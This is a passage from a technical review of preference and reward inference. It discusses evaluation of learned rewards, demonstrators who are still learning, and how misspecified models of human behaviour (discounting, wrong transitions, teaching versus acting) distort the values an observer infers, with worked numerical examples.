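| Learned by IRL, based on states | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned by IRL, based on states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The IRL method trained a policy together with each reward. The policy trained with the reward in the last row scored −5.05 in the original maze, slightly better than an agent trained on the true reward. The method therefore produced good behaviour, but this reward was useless for training another agent, even in the same maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the reward was reasonable only along the paths the first policy took.

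These scores also depend on how well training worked. With the wall moved, the reward learned from comparisons did better than the true reward, which could not happen if every agent had found its best policy. A poor result may therefore be due to the planner rather than the learned reward. Reward distances avoid this problem because they do not require a planner.

But distances can miss errors in places that the test data do not cover. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage that was correct except near one remote spot in a maze, which it made more attractive than the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.02 with data from random movements and almost 0 with data from an expert, because neither the random movements nor the expert reached that spot often enough. Agents trained on Mirage scored about −30. A mixture of random and expert movements covered more of the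 maze and raised the distance to 0.40.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

The student already knows that flying is better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. In their setting, the learner experiences the reward of each action, while the observer sees only the actions. They consider two models of the learner:

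- A no-regret learner loses less and less per choice, on average, compared with always acting in the best way. For example, the total regret might be at most 10 after 100 choices and 100 after 10,000, so the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01.
- A Boltzmann learner applies the Boltzmann formula to its current estimates of the values, which approach the true values over time. Because β is fixed, it still makes mistakes after it has learned the values.

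They then ask whether any method of inference can guarantee that the observer's average error will fall towards zero. Their answers are the same whether there is one state or many:

| Measure | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | Possible | Open |
| KL divergence between Boltzmann policies | Impossible | Open |
| Largest error in the values | Impossible | Possible |

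An observer of a no-regret learner can keep the best-response distance low by assuming that the learner's latest action is the best one. If there is one state and all rewards are between 0 and 1, the observer's total error is at most the learner's regret plus 1. With several states, the observer remembers the latest action in each, and the total error is at most the learner's regret plus the number of states. This method only copies what the learner did, so a good best-response score is very weak evidence that a program understands someone's preferences.

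Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the stronger measures can fail by considering a learner who takes the same action every time. Suppose a traveller always takes the train, although a bus and a bike are available. The train may be worth 1 and the others nothing, or all three may be worth 1/3. The traveller has no regret in either case. The two sets of values are 0.82 apart in straight-line distance, so any values the observer infers will be at least 0.41 away from one of them, however many trips the observer sees. If the trains stop running, the observer can't tell whether the bus would be just as good or worthless.

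This is a worst-case result. A no-regret learner who tried every option many times could reveal more, but the definition of no-regret doesn't require learners to do this.

A Boltzmann learner has to reveal more because it has some chance of taking every action. With one state, the observer can count how often the learner has chosen each action and work back to the values:

R(a) = (1/β) × [log p(a) − average of log p over all actions] + constant

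Here p(a) is the observed frequency of action *a*. If β = 1 and a traveller has taken the train 70 times, the bus 20 times and the bike 10 times, the inferred values are 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88, with the constant set to zero. The early choices reflect poor estimates, but they make up less of the record as it grows. Plan grammars make a similar inference when they treat probable plans as preferred ones. The proof shows that this inference works for single actions if the options are fixed, β is known, and the person's estimates improve fast enough.

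The guarantee is weak when some actions are rare. Its limit on the error is inversely proportional to the probability of the least likely action, so an action that the traveller takes 1% of the time multiplies the limit by at least 100. The guarantee also excludes all choices made before the learner has tried every action, which could be the whole record for someone with hundreds of possible plans.

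The hardest test has a positive result, while the two easier ones remain open. With one state, that result does imply weaker guarantees for the easier tests. If every inferred value is within ε of the true one, choosing the action with the highest inferred value loses at most 2ε in true value, and the Boltzmann policies for the inferred and true values must also be close. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture a stronger guarantee, without the penalty for rare actions or the gap at the start.

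They also leave open whether an observer can infer from a learner a reward that would still lead to good behaviour in a different environment. A transfer test would check this.

### Tests with real people

All these tests require a true reward to compare with, and no record of one exists for a real person. Simulated people are an imperfect substitute. Skalse and Abate cite research that found observable differences between data from people and data generated with the standard models of behaviour.

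One solution is to tell participants what to prefer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments in which people learned how much each object and type of terrain was worth in a delivery game. They practised controlling the agent, chose between examples of its behaviour, and then took a survey that tested whether they had understood the task.

Two studies of robots used a similar approach. In *CRED* (2026), the instructions defined a true reward, for example by explaining that a robot could cross grass but might use more energy doing so. Participants answered six questions per task, and the researchers measured how strongly the inferred rewards correlated with the true ones. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants learned that a robot should keep a mug upright, stay close to the table, and avoid a laptop and a person. They saw three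 movements chosen under the true reward, then answered ten questions for each of two tasks.

When researchers assign preferences to participants, they can calculate reward distances and regret from answers that contain real human errors. But participants may only be applying a rule they have just learned. Someone weighing their own comfort against an hour of travel may be less consistent, and may not know which they prefer until they try both.

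Other researchers have compared people's own judgements with the reward built into a task. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated the behaviour of simulated agents and often gave different ratings to attempts with similar scores. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared animated movements with the score shown above each one. In one kind of comparison, most of them still preferred the lower-scoring movement, because high-scoring movements can look clumsy or indirect.

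Both studies are small, but they suggest that a built-in reward is a poor substitute for what people want. A program that learned these participants' preferences accurately could score worse on that reward than one that ignored them. Fewer than half of the algorithms proposed in preference-based reinforcement learning were tested with people other than their authors, according to a review of work from 2012 to 2024 cited in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*.

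Gleave and colleagues suggest two options when the true reward is unavailable. Researchers could train a reward on a large set of human data and use it as a stand-in. They could also compare the rewards learned by several methods and put more trust in those that agree. But agreement is weak evidence if the methods share an assumption. For example, several flat models could all conclude that the taxi driver likes the streets on the detour.

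Researchers could test inferences about someone's own preferences by turning the student's funded trip into an experiment. They would first record the student's ordinary trips and the options for each, and fix the model's predictions before the experiment starts. They would then pay for some trips chosen at random, because trips that normally get funding may differ in other ways, such as distance. On some of these paid trips, they would also remove the student's favourite option to test the rest of the ranking.

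The student's choices would show whether the model had ranked the options correctly. To estimate regret, the researchers could book what the model recommended and ask how much the student would pay to change it. This would be expensive, and it would still assume that the student chooses well once money is no longer an obstacle.

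## What a wrong model of the demonstrator does to the inference

People do not always choose well. For example, someone may smoke every day while wishing to quit. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) point out in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that a model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what they value.

The mistake comes from misspecification, which means that the model's assumed link from preferences to behaviour differs from the real one. If the model leaves out temptation, the observer can explain the cigarettes only by a preference for smoking. As with the taxi driver's detours, more data can make the observer more confident of the wrong answer, because temptation biases the behaviour in the same direction every day.

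### A lapse that looks like a preference

Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. A planner with a constant discount rate could not make both choices, because a day's wait would always reduce a reward's value by the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting allows both. In its simplest form, it divides the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *d*.

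Evans and colleagues apply this to a person walking to lunch. The following numbers are invented. A donut store is four steps from home, and a vegetarian cafe is two steps further along the same street. The donuts are worth 6 to the walker and the cafe 11.

| Where the walker is | Donut store | Vegetarian cafe |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 6/5 = 1.20 | 11/7 = 1.57 |
| One step from the donut store | 6/2 = 3.00 | 11/4 = 2.75 |

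The walker sets out for the cafe and ends up eating donuts. An observer who assumes that the walker plans consistently and discounts little would take this for a trip to the donut store by someone who prefers donuts. If asked to order the walker's lunch for next week, an assistant with this model would choose donuts, although the walker would choose the cafe when deciding that far ahead.

Evans and colleagues call this walker naive because the walker does not foresee the lapse. A sophisticated planner with the same preferences foresees it and may take a longer route to avoid the donut store. If that route has eight steps, the cafe is worth 11/9 = 1.22 from home, slightly more than the 1.20 from giving in to the donuts.

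In one example, the same person eats at the donut store twice and reaches the cafe once, by the longer route. A plan grammar would give donuts a probability of 2/3. Rescaling would not change this if the cafe was open each time. A planner-based model that doesn't allow for inconsistency in the person also infers a preference for donuts, and treats the trip to the cafe as noise.

Evans and colleagues' program instead compares many combinations of preferences, beliefs, noise and discounting, including naive and sophisticated planners. It gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 27 (54%) also thought the person preferred the cafe. That is too few to distinguish from an even split, but it shows that people don't simply equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one.

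Their other experiments show how much people's explanations depend on background knowledge. When 120 participants had already seen the walker go to the cafe twice, they rated temptation as the best explanation for the later lapse or detour. Participants without this background more often suggested a false belief or a different preference. For instance, the walker might have taken the long route to reach a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. The program ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest. As in Baker and colleagues' maze experiments, the walker was not real, so there were no actual preferences to check the explanations against.

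### Which errors each model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask which wrong models of the demonstrator still lead to the right preferences. They consider an observer who assumes one behavioural model when the person follows another. With unlimited data, the observer finds a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under the assumed model. The assumed model is robust to this error if the inferred reward is always equivalent to the true one.

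They treat two rewards as equivalent in a weaker sense if both have the same best policies, and in a stronger sense if both rank all policies in the same order.

| Observer's model | When the best policies are guaranteed to be right | When the whole ranking is guaranteed to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only if the model is correct and the person uses every optimal action | Not in general, even if the model is correct |
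| Boltzmann | If the person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | If only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | If only the weight on randomness is wrong |

The Boltzmann model is therefore much safer than assuming perfect choice. Suppose a traveller prefers the plane to the train and the train to the bus, but takes the plane on 60% of trips, the train on 10% and the bus on 30%. A Boltzmann observer will correctly rank the plane first, but will rank the bus above the train. Even the weaker guarantee does not cover the naive walker, who is more likely to make the worse choice near the donut store.

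In the maximum causal entropy model, the person values the reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. This can make a worse action the most probable. Suppose an express bus is worth 1, while a station offers ten trains worth 0.5 each. A Boltzmann-rational traveller with β = 1 goes to the station 38% of the time. For a second traveller, who follows maximum causal entropy with a weight of 1 on randomness, the ten options add ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the station's value, so this traveller goes there 86% of the time. An observer who assumed the second traveller was Boltzmann-rational would conclude that the station was the better choice.

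An error in β does not change the ranking if all the rewards are free to change, because the observer can compensate by multiplying them all by the same number. The observer can't do this if one of the rewards is fixed. Suppose the observer knows that a train's higher fare reduces the traveller's reward by exactly 2, and the traveller still chooses the train over the bus 73% of the time. With β = 1, the train's extra comfort must be worth 3. If the observer assumes β = 0.5, the same choices imply that the comfort is worth 4.

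### When a small error reverses the ranking

Skalse and Abate also proved in 2023 that the usual models can't guarantee the correct optimal policies if the observer has the wrong discount rate or transition probabilities. In 2024, using the STARC distance between rewards, they proved that the models can't guarantee even a similar ranking of policies when the error in either is small, contrary to what they had presumed.

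Their theorem on discounting concerns any behavioural model that predicts the same behaviour for two rewards that differ only by potential shaping. This includes all three models in the table. The theorem can be stated as follows:

Suppose the observer uses the model with discount rate γ₁, but the person follows it with a different rate, γ₂. If actions affect what happens next in at least one state, then for every ε < 0.5 there is no guarantee that the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards is at most ε. This holds whichever discount rate is used to measure the distance.

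The size of the difference between γ₁ and γ₂ does not matter. A distance of 0.5 is very large, since it is typical of two unrelated rewards.

For example, in a small environment, a traveller can either buy a single ticket worth 10 or pay for a season ticket whose journeys will be worth 210 one step later. Paying for the season ticket has a reward of −180. The traveller's discount rate is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. The observer knows the values 10 and 210, and infers from the traveller's choices how much they mind paying.

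| | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for the season ticket | −180 | −177.9 |
| Total value of the season ticket at γ = 0.9 | −180 + 189 = 9 | −177.9 + 189 = 11.1 |
| Value of the single ticket | 10 | 10 |
| Better choice | Single ticket | Season ticket |

The inferred −177.9 fits the behaviour exactly under the observer's discount rate, because −177.9 + 0.89 × 210 also equals 9. But at the traveller's real discount rate, the inferred and true rewards rank the tickets in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1, the maximum. The error is so damaging because a large loss now and a large gain later almost cancel out.

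A similar theorem covers transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a grid where someone who tries to go right on slippery ground is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these movements, and another gives −1 for moving straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they lead to the same behaviour on slippery ground, but on dry ground the first rewards going right and the second penalises it. An observer who doesn't realise that the person was planning for slippery ground could infer the wrong one.

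Even with the right discount rate and transitions, a small error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. With β = 1, someone who values a plane at 0.01 and a car at −0.01 flies 50.5% of the time, and someone with the opposite values flies 49.5%. Skalse and Abate prove that excluding reward functions with small values does not rule out such reversals, because large rewards can also nearly cancel out. The problem is therefore not limited to people who are almost indifferent, for whom it would hardly matter.

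These are worst-case results, so one pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, even if the observer would infer almost all others accurately. Prior knowledge can rule out such pairs. For example, if the observer knows that only one transition has a reward, such as arriving at the station, a wrong discount rate no longer affects which policies are best. The theorems do not estimate how often a realistic error would cause serious harm.

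### Errors under more realistic conditions

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They do prove that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a demonstrator can be almost identical to the assumed model and still cause a very large error. But they construct this demonstrator by greatly changing the probabilities of exactly the actions in the data and leaving nearby actions alone, which is a bias that people are unlikely to have.

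Under stronger assumptions, they prove a limit that shrinks as the model improves:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The divergence is between the person's real policy and the policy the model predicts for the true reward. The number *c* comes from strong log-concavity, a condition that roughly means an action can't become less attractive as a reward parameter rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition. They also assume that only one set of parameters fits the data best, which excludes the ambiguities that shaping creates.

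They also derive a limit on the divergence itself for people who undervalue the future, but it is too loose to be very useful. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3, a true discount rate of 0.9 and an assumed rate of 0.98, the limit is 1,200, so their experiments are better evidence than this formula.

In one set of experiments, a simulated agent crossed an 8-by-4 grid with a 30% chance of slipping on each move. It could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or risk patches of lava to reach a goal worth 3, and an observer had to infer the goal's value. Some agents underestimated the chance of slipping, and others undervalued the future. In all three versions of the grid, small differences between the agent's policy and the one the observer assumed led to small errors in the inferred value.

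The researchers then used Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position. Ten people played the game, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed expert control could mistake the crash site for the target. The error in the inferred position fell as the researchers changed the observer's model from an expert policy to the one that imitated people.

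This is encouraging, but the imitation program was also the true demonstrator, so the observer's model could become exactly right. The observer also had to infer only one number in each experiment.

The disagreement with Skalse and Abate is partly about how to measure error. In the season-ticket example, the inferred cost is only about 1% too low, which would be a small relative error by Hong and colleagues' measure. Under STARC, it is the largest possible error because it reverses the choice. The estimate may be good enough for an assistant that describes the traveller's preferences, but not for one that buys the ticket.

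A bias can even make behaviour more informative if the observer knows about it. Hong and colleagues cite *Human irrationality* (2021) for the finding that observers can sometimes learn more from a biased demonstrator than from an optimal one. For example, if donuts are worth 6, an observer who sees the sophisticated walker take the long route can infer that the cafe is worth between 10.8 and 12. The walker would settle for donuts if the cafe were worth less, and could safely take the short route if it were worth more. A consistent planner who does not discount and walks straight to the cafe reveals only that it is worth more than 6.

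### Learning the bias from data

Correcting for the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. An observer who wrongly blames hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and an assistant acting on that inference might create more late nights.

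Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn how the demonstrator plans. They modeled the planner as a value iteration network, a neural network that imitates a standard planning algorithm with adjustable parameters. Their simulated demonstrators moved around a grid with attractive and unattractive places. Some were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, some misjudged the chance of slipping, and some were myopic and noticed only nearby rewards.

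When some of the true rewards were available, the program worked in two steps:

1. On tasks with known rewards, adjust the network until it reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour.
2. On new tasks, keep the network fixed and adjust the reward until the network's behaviour matches the demonstrator's.

The known rewards help rule out explanations like the anti-rational student, who always chooses the worst plan. A version without known rewards learned the planner and the rewards together, on the assumption that the demonstrator was close to optimal. Both versions also assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks.

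Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss far outweighed the gain from learning the bias. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person was therefore the better choice. This comparison depends on the neural networks of 2019, and Shah and colleagues expected their method to improve with better ones.

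Better networks would still need tasks with known rewards. Experiments with assigned preferences could supply these, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that biases probably vary between kinds of task.

### Acting and teaching

A demonstrator may also choose actions for their effect on the observer. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) distinguishes a literal person, who simply pursues a goal, from a pedagogic one, who acts so that a robot will learn the goal. The robot can interpret behaviour as ordinary action or as teaching.

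Suppose an assistant wants to know whether a commuter likes the park, and initially considers both answers equally likely. These are invented probabilities for a commuter who is just going to work:

| Route | Commuter likes the park | Commuter is indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the station | 20% | 60% |
| Along the edge of the park | 50% | 35% |
| All the way round the park | 30% | 5% |

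A commuter who wanted to teach the assistant would choose the clearest signal. Someone who liked the park would always go all the way round it, and someone indifferent would always go straight to the station. If the assistant picks the more probable answer, and guesses when its model excludes the observed route, it is right this often:

| Assistant's assumption | Commuter is just going to work | Commuter is teaching |
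|---|---|---|
| Just going to work | 70% | 100% |
| Teaching | 66% | 100% |

The paper proves that mistaking ordinary action for teaching always gives a worse result than mistaking teaching for ordinary action. A literal robot already has the best interpretation of a literal person, so switching to a pedagogic interpretation can only worsen the result. A pedagogic person chooses actions that help a literal robot, so teaching can only improve the robot's result. In the example, the first change lowers the result from 70% to 66%, and the second raises it from 70% to 100%.

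An assistant that is unsure should therefore treat behaviour as ordinary action. This advice assumes that teachers know how the robot learns, and real teachers may not. Even if the assistant follows it, teaching can still lead to wrong inferences with a plan grammar, which relies on frequencies. A traveller who shows the assistant each way to reach a city once will seem to like them all equally.

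### What a correct hierarchy fixes

The flat Boltzmann model also cannot account for the taxi driver who detours past work, because at some junctions the driver's most probable move is not the best one. A model with the right options removes this error by treating the detour as part of a familiar route. It does not correct a wrong discount rate or a false belief about traffic, since the observer still uses both to calculate the value of each option. The observer also cannot tell from the model whether the driver was working or showing a trainee the way.

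Temptation can affect the choice between options as well as the choice between single steps. Cundy and Filan's model assumes that people choose options consistently, so it would need a further change to represent the walker who means to reach the cafe but stops for donuts.

A hierarchical model may also attribute behaviour to the wrong cause. The sophisticated walker's long route to the cafe looks much like the taxi driver's detour, so the model could attribute both to habit. A shorter route would suit the taxi driver, but it would take the walker straight past the donut store.
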